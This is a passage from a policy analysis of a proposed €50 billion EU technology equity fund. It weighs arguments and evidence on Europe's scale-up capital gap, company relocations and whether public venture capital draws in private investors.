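Private funds commonly sell their investments within about ten years. One official told the Financial Times that the new fund's investments would be long-term and stable, according to Kommersant. A fund with no closing date could reinvest its profits and wait for a quantum company to mature, but its private investors would need another way to get their money out. They would also bear most of the loss if the fund accepted a lower offer to keep a company in European hands. Suppose an American company offers €10 billion for the company in the example, while the best European offer is €8 billion. Accepting the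 European offer would cost the fund €280 million on its 14% stake. If private investors had put in six euros for every public euro, on equal terms, they would lose €240 million of that, though they may not care who owns the company.

Under EU rules, a government generally gives a company no state aid when it buys shares at the same time and on the same terms as private investors who put in substantial sums. If the government takes a first-loss position, the terms are no longer the same. An EU exemption for smaller investment schemes allows public investors to take a first loss of up to 25% of the investment, but only for amounts per company far below €300 million. State-aid rules normally don't cover money that the EU manages itself, so the problem is mainly with national contributions, which the Commission would have to assess even though it had proposed the fund. A company that receives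 unlawful aid has to repay it with interest, so private investors have a reason to want the Commission's decision before they commit their money.

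## The main positions on the fund

Most people who have commented on the fund want Europe to depend less on foreign technology, and few oppose public investment on principle. They disagree about whether money is what European technology companies lack most, whether the EU can invest it well, and whether €50 billion is enough to make a difference. The fund is so new that direct responses to it are still scarce, and many of the best arguments come from discussions of earlier EU funds and plans.

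### Dependence as a security risk

Virkkunen presents the fund as a matter of security as well as growth. At the launch, she linked it to Europe's technological sovereignty and economic security, according to *L'UE veut un fonds souverain de 50 milliards pour l'IA* (Agence France-Presse in Blick, 2026). *EU’s New Technology Chief Prioritizes Quantum for Europe’s Sovereignty* (The Quantum Insider, 2024) reports that she made a similar case for quantum technology at her European Parliament confirmation hearing two years earlier.

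The Commission set out the reasoning more fully in June 2026, when it presented the Technological Sovereignty Package. The package consists of a second Chips Act, a law on cloud computing and AI, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector. Euronews' *L'UE lance une offensive technologique pour réduire sa dépendance* (2026) reports that it was meant to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China. In its *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package*, the Commission describes a technologically sovereign Europe as one that can build up the technologies and infrastructure it relies on most, and keep control of them and its data.

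The same document lists several reasons for governments to want this. A country that runs its military communications or public administration on foreign infrastructure may lose some of its freedom to act. Regulators have limited power over systems they cannot inspect or that operate under foreign law. The companies that build digital infrastructure also shape its technical standards, so a region that builds little has less say in them.

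Two disputes in 2025 illustrated the risk. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email, though Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court. A few months later, the Dutch government took power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of chips finished at Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

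Private investors have little reason to take such risks into account. Suppose a bank can choose between an established American cloud provider and a newer European one that charges slightly more. The American service may well be the sensible choice for that bank. But if most European banks choose it, a single sanctions dispute could affect all of them at once, and no bank can prevent that by paying more for the European service. Investors in the European provider earn nothing from the protection it gives everyone else, so they will invest less than that protection is worth.

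CEPS's *The EU should create a Quantum Sovereign Fund* (2026) applies this argument to quantum technology. It argues that private incentives alone will not produce enough investment in new technologies that need a lot of capital, benefit many other industries and are strategically important.

The fund's supporters also argue that good companies should be able to find the money they need in Europe. Virkkunen repeated in Dublin on 30 November that no company should have to leave for lack of finance. She said the coming years would determine whether Europe becomes an industrial power in quantum technology or keeps producing research that is "commercialised elsewhere", Stanciuc reports. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made the same case for the smaller Scaleup Europe Fund. She announced it in 2025 so that "the best of Europe Choose Europe", according to a Commission notice republished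 by LISAvienna, a life-science organisation in Vienna. When the Commission completed its legal steps in August 2026, she said growing companies would now find what they need "right here in Europe".

French President Emmanuel Macron backs the €50 billion figure, according to HedgeCo Insights. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he called for more public and private investment in AI on 3 December. France has an economic interest in the fund as well as a strategic one, because it is home to Mistral and several quantum companies that could seek investment.

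Much of the supporters' case goes back to *The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy. Draghi urged the EU to close its innovation gap with the United States and China and to depend less on other powers. He argued that private investors were unlikely to pay for most of the necessary investment without public support, and he favoured joint EU funding for some of it, including breakthrough innovation. The fund follows that advice more directly than the June package because none of the package's four parts was an equity fund.

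Supporters can make a strong case that dependence can be dangerous, but it is harder to show that buying shares reduces it. Nexperia already made many of its chips in Europe, but even under European ownership it would have needed its Chinese factories to finish them. For the fund to improve security, a company must stay in Europe because of the investment, develop a product that can compete with the foreign one, persuade customers to switch, and avoid depending on foreign suppliers for the most important parts.

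### Customers, savings and rules

Draghi thought money was only part of the problem. He wrote that innovative companies trying to grow in Europe meet inconsistent and restrictive rules at every stage, and that many founders therefore seek American venture capital and expand in the American market. If he is right, investors put less money into European companies partly because those companies have a harder time growing.

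A company that sells AI software to hospitals can look for customers in the United States across a very large market with one main language. In the EU it faces 27 health systems, which buy in different ways and often want the product in their own language. The company may need lawyers and sales staff in each country before it earns anything there. An investor who expects slower sales will offer less for the shares. Even if a public fund offers more, the hospitals are no easier to reach.

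Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, made fragmentation the main theme of *Much More Than a Market*, his 2024 report on the EU's single market. He proposed a common set of company rules that businesses could choose instead of national ones. The Commission has taken up the idea as EU Inc, and its material on the June package lists it among the measures that should make it easier for businesses to expand.

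Europeans save a great deal, but they keep much of the money in bank deposits, and many countries pay pensions mainly from current contributions instead of investing in advance. Europe therefore has fewer large pension funds than the United States to put a small part of their assets into risky companies. Its stock markets are also smaller and divided among countries, which matters to venture investors because they eventually have to sell their shares. If a company cannot list at a good price in Europe, its owners may list it in New York or sell it to an American competitor, even if a European fund paid for its expansion. Supporters of pension and stock-market reform could fairly argue that the new fund would delay this problem by some years without solving it.

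A lack of customers may matter more in quantum technology than a lack of capital. CEPS describes a circular problem in which buyers hesitate to adopt immature products, while investors wait for credible sales before committing larger sums. It warns that even the planned quantum communication network will do little for industry if public bodies keep making fragmented, short-term purchases of equipment for it. GeekRadar makes a similar point about the Act, suggesting that access to a test facility and a first public customer could help a quantum start-up sooner than the fund.

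Businesses often mention regulation. Large companies at an AI congress in Paris on 3 December asked for faster administrative procedures, according to RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Early in 2026, before the Commission proposed the Act, an investor cited by the website Asset Physics wanted the EU to reduce regulatory barriers and speed up commercialisation. DIGITALEUROPE's December 2025 position paper advised against regulating quantum technology until it had matured and the gaps in existing rules were clear.

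But hardly any of these people say that capital is unimportant. The companies in Paris also asked for more resources for infrastructure, the investor wanted far more private capital, and DIGITALEUROPE warned that without substantial new funding, Europe could lose promising companies before the Act takes effect. CEPS also wanted a fund, provided the EU coordinated it with public purchasing. Their statements support doing more than setting up a fund, but are weaker evidence against having one. Industry groups also have an obvious interest in asking for both lighter rules and more money.

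The Commission can reply that it is working on these other obstacles. The June package includes measures to raise demand for European chips and to use public purchasing to support European cloud and AI companies. Reforming pensions or company law across 27 countries could take many years, and a company that needs €500 million next year cannot wait that long, which is a good reason to invest before the reforms are complete. Those who see capital as a secondary problem would answer that the fund might make governments less willing to attempt the reforms, because announcing an investment is much easier than changing a pension system.

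One could test the two explanations by looking at companies that already have paying customers in several countries. If they still cannot raise large sums in Europe, a lack of capital is probably the obstacle. If mainly companies without such customers struggle to raise money, more funding may keep them in business without making them competitive.

### Public investors and private money

Yajush Gupta, founding editor of the business site Industry Contents, has criticised the fund, comparing it with earlier EU programmes. He argues that the EU succeeds when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and falls short when it depends on private money. He predicts that the fund will be set up, but smaller and later than the Commission has announced. Gerke warns in *Sovereign Technology Equity Fund* that it could fail over the EU budget.

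Gupta's distinction makes sense, because the EU can control its own purchases but not investors' decisions. But his examples also differ in difficulty. One success is the EU's programme to buy supercomputers, and one failure is its attempt to double Europe's share of the world chip market. Buying a supercomputer is far easier, so the method of financing may explain only some of the difference in results.

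Doubts about whether public bodies invest well long predate this fund. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had increased its support for venture capital without fully assessing how much the market needed or could absorb. Draghi complained that officials, rather than leading scientists and innovation experts, mostly ran the European Innovation Council. *EU Innovation Policy* (2024), by the economists Clemens Fuest, Jean Tirole and colleagues, also called for independent experts to have more influence over the council.

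Politics can distort investment decisions. A government that contributes money will want some of it to go to domestic companies, even when better ones are elsewhere. Officials may also find it hard to abandon a company they have publicly called strategic, especially if it employs many people. A private fund that keeps supporting a failing company eventually has trouble raising money, while a public one may be able to ask for more.

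The fund could also end up with the weaker deals. An American investor that has known a company for years and can tell that its technology works may want to buy all the available shares itself. An investor with doubts will be happier to let a public fund take part. Over many deals, a fund that knows less than its competitors may therefore invest too often in companies that others did not want. Hiring an experienced manager reduces this problem, and private investors who risk their own money on equal terms are a further check.

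An official who spoke to the Financial Times said the EU needs the fund because stable, long-term investment in risky assets is the opposite of what it normally does, according to Kommersant. A public investor may be able to wait longer than a private fund, but an institution that has rarely made such investments has little practice at choosing them.

The supporters' own security argument gives another reason to doubt that private money will follow. Suppose the fund wants to invest €700 million in a chip company, with €600 million from private investors and €100 million of public money. Adjusted for risk, the investment is worth only €665 million. On equal terms, private investors expect to lose €30 million and the public €5 million, so the private investors refuse. Governments that value the reduced dependence at €50 million would still benefit if they covered the entire expected loss of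 €35 million, which is 35% of the public money.

That could be a reasonable price for security, but it is not an investment that pays for itself. If officials want the fund to back companies whose value to Europe exceeds their value to shareholders, they will probably have to offer private investors better terms. If they believe Europe has many profitable companies that lack only a large enough local investor, equal terms should be enough. But American investors would then also have good reason to finance those companies, and the fund would mainly change who owns them.

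EQT, which manages the EU's smaller Scaleup Europe Fund, is more optimistic than HedgeCo Insights. In *If you're building something extraordinary in Europe*, EQT writes that many promising companies have had "no choice but to look elsewhere" for capital, and that the Scaleup Europe Fund combines public and private money to address this. EQT knows the market well, but it also makes money from managing such funds. HedgeCo Insights expects the new fund to attract private investors to large deals if it is well designed, but warns that it could distort share prices or crowd out private funds if it is badly governed.

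### Too small or too thinly spread

Virkkunen called €50 billion a "sufficient starting point", Gupta reports. Others consider it insufficient, although the best-known statements of this view concern EU technology funding in general. Draghi wrote that the EU spread its research programme across too many fields. DIGITALEUROPE similarly complained in 2025 that Europe divided its quantum technology efforts among different funding programmes, national strategies and areas of research. The Commission estimates that technological sovereignty requires about €500 billion in investment, ten times the fund's target.

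The case for concentrating the fund on a few companies is strongest where a company needs a minimum amount of money to compete. If developing a leading AI model and finding customers for it costs €20 billion, for example, ten companies with €2 billion each may produce ten models that few people choose. Even if each company were well run and profitable in some niche, Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers for the best models. Quantum companies currently need much less, so €2 billion could have a large effect on one of them, but nobody has said how much of the fund quantum companies would receive.

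Some critics find the fund too small, and others find it too thinly spread. More money would satisfy the first group but could make the fund harder for governments to accept. Limiting the fund to one or two technologies would address the second complaint at no extra cost. CEPS proposed something like this when it asked for a fund devoted to quantum technology. But a narrower fund would offer less to countries whose companies work in other fields, so their governments would have less reason to contribute.

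Concentration also conflicts with ordinary investment practice. A prudent manager spreads money over many companies because most of them may fail. A government that wants a European supplier of a particular technology may prefer to invest heavily in the one company that could provide it, and risk losing the whole investment. A limit on each investment, like the one in the Scaleup Europe Fund, protects investors but can leave a company without enough money.

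Supporters could answer that the fund does not have to pay for everything. A European investor that leads a deal can attract others, and a successful company can later raise money on the stock market or pay for growth from sales. The €50 billion would then support more investment than it could pay for alone, but only if private investors join in and the companies find customers.

### Points on which the positions part

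Several of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence from earlier funds and companies can help to resolve them.

| Disputed fact | Supporters' answer | Doubters' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why companies leave Europe | European investors cannot provide large enough sums | Customers, stock markets and simpler rules attract them elsewhere |
| How private investors would respond | Public money would bring in capital that would otherwise stay away | They would hold back, or the fund would replace money they were ready to invest |
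| Whether the EU can invest well | An experienced manager can choose companies and wait longer than private funds | Political pressure would lead to poor choices and keep failing companies alive |
| Whether €50 billion is enough | It is enough to begin with, and successful companies can raise more | It is too little, or covers too many fields, to build a leading company |
| Whether ownership reduces dependence | European shareholders help keep technology under European control | A European company may still need foreign chips, parts or cloud services |
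| Whether the public share will arrive | The EU, governments and the European Investment Bank can provide it | Budget disputes would make the fund smaller and later |

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts:

- **The price of security.** Taxpayers might earn less from a company that makes Europe safer than from an ordinary investment. People can agree on the size of that loss and still disagree about whether to accept it.
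- **Who bears the risk.** Better terms for private investors could make the fund larger, but taxpayers would carry more of the losses or receive less of the gains.
- **Fairness between countries.** Choosing the most promising companies could send much of the money to a few member states. Spreading it more evenly might produce weaker investments, but countries with fewer technology companies would get more for their contributions.
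- **Openness to allies.** Matthias Bauer and Fredrik Erixon of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, warned in *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty* (2020) that the pursuit of sovereignty could turn into protectionism. At the Dublin conference, Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation said that Europe's borders were becoming "a bit too tight" for the partners and chips it still needs. Someone who trusts American suppliers more than Chinese ones may want the fund to replace only some foreign technology, while someone who fears any outside control will want it to replace much more.

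## Whether a shortage of late-stage capital drives European companies abroad

When Virkkunen says that no company should have to leave Europe for lack of finance, she assumes that some now do. Strong evidence shows that European technology companies raise less money than American ones as they grow. It is much harder to show that this causes them to leave, and many of those that leave do so long before they need investments as large as the fund would make.

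### What the quantum figures measure

Europe has about a third of the world's quantum companies and more announced public funding than the United States, but it attracts less private investment. Stanciuc reports that American quantum start-ups raised about €7 billion in 2025, while those in the EU raised €1.1 billion.

The better-known figures, 5% for Europe and 50% for the United States, are percentages of all the private money that quantum companies worldwide receive. Some reports word this loosely. The Manila Times' *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap* (2026), for example, could leave readers thinking that European investors put 5% of their capital into quantum computing. Europe's 5% is based on where the companies are, not where the investors are, so it includes money from a Californian fund that buys shares in a Finnish company.

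The European Commission used this comparison in its July 2025 strategy without giving a source or a year, just before a sentence that cites Draghi's report. SwissCore's *Quantum*, an article by Switzerland's research liaison office in Brussels, gives the same shares in its account of that report, but for quantum computing alone. If the shares come from that report, the data date from 2024 at the latest. The gap appears to have been smaller in 2025, when American start-ups raised about six times as much as European ones, rather than ten times. If the United States still received half of the world total, the EU's share would be about 8%.

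Such shares can change quickly because a few deals make up much of the total. Quantinuum, a British-American company, raised $600 million in one round in 2025, according to The Quantum Journal. That is about half of what all the EU's quantum start-ups raised that year. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, put private venture capital for quantum technology at around €6 billion worldwide. American start-ups raised more than that in 2025 alone.

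Europe has a third of the quantum companies, but that does not mean it should receive a third of the money. The Commission's strategy describes the EU's quantum companies as mostly small, with unstable revenue and few industrial customers in the near term. More than half were founded in 2018 or later, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU well-positioned in quantum technology but faces challenges in scaling up* (2025). The EU holds only 6% of quantum patents, compared with 46% for China and 23% for the United States. That could mean European companies have less technology worth funding, or that they lacked the money to develop and protect it.

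### The European Investment Bank's study

The most detailed evidence covers technology companies in general. *The scale-up gap* (Fratto, Gatti and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the European Investment Bank, compares companies in the EU with those in San Francisco and London. It uses data from PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and includes companies that completed at least one deal between 2013 and 2023 at a valuation of $500 million to $10 billion.

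The economists added up what each company at least ten years old had raised since it was founded. For the first five years, the averages were similar in all three places. San Francisco companies then pulled ahead, and by the tenth year the European ones had raised about half as much. The difference remained after the economists adjusted for industry, founding year and the business cycle. It ranged from 29% in Germany to 60% in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

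| Scale-ups in the study by Fratto and colleagues | EU | San Francisco | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 261 | 248 | 70 |
| Deals at the $500 million mark with a foreign lead or sole investor | 82% | 14% | 80% |
| Companies that listed on a stock exchange | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Companies that merged or found a buyer | 26% | 26% | 37% |

San Francisco probably has the deepest pool of venture capital in the world, so the gap with the United States as a whole might be smaller. But the sample leaves out every company that failed before it reached $500 million. If some of them failed for lack of money, the study understates the problem.

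The European Investment Bank also has an interest in the study's result. The study recommends more public support and praises the bank's existing programmes, and the bank would be a partner in the new fund. Its president, Nadia Calviño, has promoted its investment plans as a way to keep European technology in Europe, according to ITPro's *European bank aims to keep startups local*. This interest is a reason to examine the study's explanation closely, but little reason to doubt its amounts, which come from a database that investors themselves use.

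According to the study, the root cause of the gap is that Europe's capital markets are too small and fragmented. Between 2013 and 2023, venture capital funds in the EU raised only 5% of the money that such funds raised from investors worldwide, while American funds raised 52%. EU companies received 8.1% of the world's venture capital over roughly the same period, so more of it flowed into the EU than out.

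Europe especially lacks large funds. According to the study, there were 137 American venture funds of more than $1 billion and only 11 in the EU. Among funds that specialise in quantum technology, Quantonation in Paris has €220 million and 55North in Denmark has €300 million. If 55North limited each investment to 6% of its capital, as the Scaleup Europe Fund does, it could put at most €18 million into one company. IT-Online reports that investors offered Quantonation more than it had asked for, so private money for European quantum companies exists. But it comes in amounts that suit young companies and are too small to pay for a factory.

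### Scarce capital or fewer companies to fund

European companies might raise less because investors have too little money for them, or because fewer of them could make good use of $500 million. Either would produce the gap the study found. When it prepared the Quantum Act, the European Commission listed both kinds of problem, citing scarce late-stage capital as well as weak demand and fragmented public purchasing.

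Fratto and colleagues also counted companies by size. Between 2021 and 2023, the EU had nearly 7,000 venture-backed companies worth less than $50 million, a little over half as many as the United States. Between $50 million and $500 million, it had 15% as many, and between $500 million and $10 billion, it had 12% as many (178 compared with 1,496). The EU therefore falls behind mostly before companies are large enough for the new fund. But a valuation is the price that investors pay, so if capital is scarce, a European company will be valued lower than an identical American one and may fall into a lower bracket for that reason alone.

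The economists compared companies by who financed the deal in which each reached $500 million. Companies with European investors had raised money about as fast as those with foreign ones. If a lack of European money were the whole explanation, the companies with foreign investors should have raised money faster. Supporters of the fund could answer that both groups may have had foreign investors in other rounds. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that European companies only need access to more capital.

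Green technology is another difficult case for that view. It is the only sector in which EU companies receive venture capital on a scale comparable to American ones, even though Europe's savers and pension funds are the same for every sector. The study attributes this to strong demand, regulation, subsidies and some very large single investments. Investors seem willing to put large sums into European companies when they expect those companies to have customers. Those expectations can be wrong, as they were for the Swedish battery maker Northvolt, which raised billions and went bankrupt in 2025.

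There is good evidence that the supply of capital matters too. When interest rates rose in 2022, venture capital investment fell by 17% in the EU and 36% in the United States, and European scale-ups suffered more than younger companies. The quality of these companies cannot have fallen so much in a year. The figures for AI also suggest a general shortage of capital more than a reluctance to back the technology. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI's share of European venture capital has risen to 27%. In the United States, AI's share was 34% between 2020 and 2025, but the total was far larger, at €1.33 trillion, so AI received about €450 billion.

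Savings habits explain part of the difference. EU households keep about 30% of their financial wealth in cash or similarly safe assets, compared with 12% in the United States. The Manila Times puts Europe's pension assets at €3 trillion and reports that pension and endowment funds supply only a small share of venture capital. Moving 1% of those pension assets into venture capital would provide €30 billion, more than two-thirds of the private money the new fund would need if it raised six private euros for every public one.

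In a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, Mack (2024) found that EU countries where households invest more of their savings in capital markets have more venture capital relative to the size of their economies. But those countries also tend to spend more on research and development. Their companies may attract more money because local savers have more to invest, or because better research produces better companies.

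Surveys don't settle the question either. In a survey by the European Investment Fund (EIF), 66% of venture capital managers said companies had too few opportunities to finance their expansion in Europe. They know the market, but the EIF invests in many venture funds, whose managers would gain from more public money. In another survey, around 42% of companies with venture capital called recruiting skilled people one of their main challenges. A speaker at a discussion covered by The Next Web (2026) said of quantum technology that talent goes "where the global leaders are, not only where the money is".

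The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Where few companies grow large, few investors learn to manage large deals and few experienced founders start or finance new companies. A large public fund could help break that cycle, but it would take longer than if good companies were already waiting for money. Nobody has published a count of companies that already have customers in several countries and lack only a European lead investor.

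### When and why companies leave

A College of Europe team led by Niklas Patzig, working with the European Investment Bank, traced relocations among the same scale-ups. Fratto and colleagues report that 15% of those founded in the EU had relocated, compared with 9% of the American and 12% of the London companies. In about half of all cases, the company had opened a second headquarters and kept the first. About 12% of the EU companies had relocated outside the EU. The true rate may be higher, because the sample consists of companies with headquarters in the EU, San Francisco or London and could miss some that had moved elsewhere entirely.

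Draghi's report contains a higher figure for unicorns, which are young private companies worth more than $1 billion. Of 147 unicorns from the EU, 40 (27%) had moved their headquarters abroad, 32 of them to the United States, according to Roucher's reading notes, *Draghi report*. The samples differ, but the most valuable companies may also be the most likely to leave, and those would matter most to the new fund.

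The timing of relocations is less consistent with the case for the fund. Most EU companies that relocated did so after their series A or series B rounds, the first large rounds after seed funding. At that age, European companies have on average raised about as much as those in San Francisco. A company seeking €20 million might move to California to be near investors, but it would not be a candidate for a €300 million investment.

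Supporters can reply that a founder who expects to need €500 million in six years, and knows of no European investor who could provide it, has a reason to move early. A large European fund might therefore keep companies in Europe years before investing in them. This is plausible, but the relocation figures don't test it. They show that companies usually didn't raise more money until one or two years after moving. Patzig's team concluded that moving was not directly a condition of funding, though it may help companies meet new investors.

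Most European start-ups that take American investment seem to stay in Europe, at least for a while. The study cites an estimate by the researchers Weik and Braun that roughly one in ten early American venture investments leads the start-up to relocate. Companies that stay may still come under foreign ownership, which worries the Commission for security reasons, but that is a different problem from losing their jobs and laboratories.

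Many moves have more to do with a sale than with a search for capital. Companies that relocated were twice as likely to be sold as those that stayed (30% against 15%), and 73% of the relocated companies that were sold moved in the same year as the sale. More than 60% of the EU scale-ups that were sold went to foreign buyers, usually American ones, compared with 13% in San Francisco.

European start-ups go abroad partly because large European companies rarely buy them. The EU companies that invest most in research spent only 2% of their acquisition money inside the EU between 2013 and 2023.

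Companies also go abroad to list their shares. Of the EU scale-ups that went public, 38% did so outside Europe, mostly in the United States. Their valuations rose more than those of companies that listed in the EU, even though they generally raised less money from the listing. This suggests that many went abroad for a better share price rather than more capital. The companies that chose New York may also have been stronger ones that would have done well anywhere.

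### Companies that left and companies that stayed

Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind says it joined Google to speed up its research. A European fund of the planned size could have matched the price, but Google also offered computing power and years of financial support. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost more than Google had reportedly paid for it. Few funds could make such a commitment, because they invest a fixed sum and eventually have to return it.

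Cambridge Quantum, a British software company, merged with the quantum computing division of the American industrial group Honeywell in 2021 to form Quantinuum. Honeywell became the majority owner and promised to invest up to $300 million. The companies said the merger would combine Cambridge Quantum's software with Honeywell's machines. The British company therefore gained both capital and hardware, and money from a European fund would have replaced only the capital.

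The Finnish quantum computer maker IQM comes closer to the case that supporters have in mind. In early 2026, it announced plans to list in the United States by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, a listed shell company that exists to buy a private one. IT-Online reports that IQM had reached a valuation of $1 billion about six months earlier. The Quantum Journal values the deal at $1.8 billion and writes that it would help pay for quantum computers that tolerate errors. A large European investor might have offered an alternative. But several quantum computing companies, such as IonQ and Rigetti, are already listed in the United States, so investors there are used to valuing them. IQM also doesn't have to move its laboratories out of Finland to list there.

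Fratto and colleagues give the example of Enterome, a biotechnology company that stayed in Paris. It raised about €210 million over six rounds from investors that included French, Danish and Swiss backers. The European Investment Bank provided €40 million in loans in 2018, which the study calls instrumental in attracting other finance, though this is the bank's assessment of its own customer. Enterome also raised less in total than the new fund might invest in a single deal. Its history shows that a European company can fund years of expensive research without leaving, but not that it could raise €500 million.

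Mistral has raised much more and is still in Paris. American venture capital firms led two of its large early rounds, in 2023 and 2024, before ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2025 that the company was not for sale and planned to list on a stock exchange. Mistral has a commercial reason to stay, because governments and companies that want an alternative to American AI are among its most likely customers. A quantum start-up whose most likely buyers are American cloud companies does not have this reason to stay, even if it has a European shareholder.

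## Whether public investment draws in private investors

Officials hope that each public euro in the fund will bring in up to six more. Research on smaller programmes offers some support for this, since companies with both public and private investors tend to raise more money than those with private investors alone. But those programmes made far smaller investments, and the EU's existing equity funds aim to bring in less for each public euro. Auditors also found that an earlier EU investment plan raised much less than its managers reported.

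### How a public investor attracts or displaces others

Suppose a chip company needs €700 million for a factory and private investors are ready to provide €600 million. A partly built factory cannot make chips, so nobody invests unless someone supplies the last €100 million. If a public fund does, the other €600 million follows, which is six euros of private money for each public euro. This is the best case for such a ratio, and it is most likely in projects with a high minimum cost.

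A public investor can also attract others by taking on some of their risk, for example through a first-loss position, or by vouching for the company. An insurer with no physicists cannot judge a quantum computer, but it may invest once a fund with the right experts has examined it and invested its own money. Economists call this certification, and it works only if the public fund is known to reject weak companies.

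Some evidence suggests that EU backing draws in private investors. The European Court of Auditors (2019), in *Centrally managed EU interventions for venture capital*, surveyed managers of venture capital funds, most of whom valued the checks that the European Investment Fund (EIF) makes before it invests. The auditors wrote that the market often sees these checks as a "seal of approval". In a later audit, they found that EU branding had helped small companies attract further investment, according to WBC-RTI.info's *European Court of Auditors publishes report on SME Instrument* (2020). Such approval probably matters less in a €700 million deal, where every large investor can afford its own experts. In the survey of fund managers, 45% also said the EIF had taken more than a year to approve an application, and few companies in the middle of a funding round can wait that long.

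When a public fund displaces private investors, it often does so by paying more for shares. Suppose a private investor is about to pay €200 million for new shares in a company. A public fund that will accept a lower return offers €250 million for the same shares, and the private investor withdraws. The public fund spends €250 million, but the company receives only €50 million more than it would have otherwise, so each public euro adds 20 cents to the company's funding. Private funds may also raise less money in future if they expect to keep losing deals to the public fund.

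Canada is often cited as a case where public support displaced private investors. Its governments gave tax credits to people who bought shares in certain venture funds, and critics accused those funds of outbidding private ones. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, found suggestive evidence that government-backed venture capital in Canada crowded out private money and helped companies less than private venture capital did. They said their data could not show whether the country was better or worse off overall.

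### Counting money that would have come anyway

A leverage figure alone cannot show whether public money attracted private money, because that depends on how much private investors would have put in without the public fund. If a public fund invests *P* and private investors put in *V* alongside it, the reported leverage is *V*/*P*. If they would have put in *W* anyway, each public euro attracted (*V* − *W*)/*P* euros of private money.

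In the chip factory example, *P* is €100 million and *V* is €600 million, so the reported leverage is always six. The true effect depends on *W*:

| Private money without the public fund (*W*) | Private money attracted per public euro | Extra money for the company |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €6 | €700 million |
| €300 million | €3 | €400 million |
| €600 million | €0 | €100 million |
| €700 million | −€1 | €0 |

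In the last row, private investors would have paid for the whole factory, and the public fund took the place of one of them.

Nobody can observe *W* directly. The company has a reason to call the public money essential, and the other investors may not know what they would have done. A commercially minded manager makes the problem worse, because the safest way to earn a good return is to join deals that private investors already want.

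New money for one company may also come at the expense of another. The Dutch pension fund ABP has committed €250 million to the Scaleup Europe Fund and is planning a €1 billion push into venture capital, according to AltAssets' *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund as pension giant plans* (2026). If the €250 million is part of that €1 billion, and ABP would have invested the full amount anyway, the EU has influenced only where the money went, and other European venture funds might have received it instead.

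### Research on government venture capital

Researchers have a similar difficulty measuring the effect of public money. If a public fund chooses promising companies, they will do well even if its money makes no difference. If it invests in companies that private investors rejected, they may do badly even though the money helped.

The best-known international comparison, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), compares companies whose venture capital came from public investors, private investors or both. Companies with both kinds of investor raised more than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with public investors alone. They were also more likely to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer, largely because they had raised more.

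Brander and colleagues then compared whole markets, which deals with part of the counting problem. Markets with more public venture capital had more venture-backed companies and more money per company. If public funds only replaced private ones, these markets should not have had more venture capital overall, so the economists concluded that public money largely adds to private money. But governments may also spend more where an industry is already growing, which would produce the same pattern.

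An earlier working paper version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), dealt with the selection problem more directly by using instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that affects whether a company gets public money but does not otherwise affect its success. One example would be the local supply of public venture capital, if it were unrelated to the quality of local companies. The results suggested that hidden differences between companies did not explain the effects of public funding. This finding depends on the assumption that the chosen factor has no other influence on success, which nobody can fully test.

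Three other findings in the working paper bear on the fund's design. Companies that got a moderate share of their money from public sources did better than those with only private investors, but companies with a large public share did worse. The poor results came mostly from investments made when private venture capital was abundant. The good results applied only to venture firms that governments supported but did not own outright.

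A fund that raised a seventh of its money from public sources and had an independent private manager would fit these conditions well, though less so if private investors held back and governments filled the gap. The second finding suggests that public money is more useful in some industries than in others. Investors are competing to buy into the best AI companies, so a public fund is more likely to displace private investors there than in quantum hardware, where large private investments are still rare in Europe.

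The measure of success in this research is a problem for the fund's supporters. A company bought by an American competitor counts as a success because its investors got their money back, but the Commission doesn't want American competitors to buy companies it considers strategic.

European studies reach similar conclusions about mixed investment, though in one the benefit depended on who led the deal. In a 2014 article in Research Policy, Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu studied the sales and employment of young European technology companies. They found that public venture capital alone had a negligible effect. Joint public and private investments raised sales growth, but only when a private investor led the deal. In 2017, with Douglas Cumming, they found that joint deals were more likely than purely private ones to end with the company being sold or listed on a stock market.

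Officials want the new fund to invest enough to lead deals, but Grilli and Murtinu found no benefit from public investors in that role. Their finding may not fully apply to this fund, because a private manager investing mostly private money might behave like any other private lead investor. Whether the fund draws in private investors may therefore depend on who makes its decisions, which the Commission has not yet decided.

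In a 2019 working paper, European Investment Fund (EIF) researchers Elitsa Pavlova and Simone Signore matched start-ups that had received EIF-backed venture capital with similar ones that had received no venture capital. The EIF-backed start-ups grew faster. Matching removes differences that appear in the data, such as a company's age, industry and location, but it cannot remove differences in the founders' talent. The comparison also measures the benefit of having any venture capital at all. Showing that the EIF's involvement mattered would require comparing EIF-backed start-ups with ones that had only private backers.

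The European Court of Auditors noted that an EU-funded research project had reached a similar result in 2011. The project covered companies in seven member states and one other country, and found that venture capital considerably improved their growth, productivity and innovation. But it too covered venture capital from all sources.

Most of this evidence comes from small deals. The venture funds that the EU supported between 1998 and 2018 invested an average of €3 million per company, and less than €5 million even in companies at the growth stage. The new fund would make single investments at least 60 times that size. The case for public money could be stronger for such large investments because fewer investors can afford them, which makes a missing €100 million harder to replace. But the companies are also better known and more likely to have other offers, which could weaken the case.

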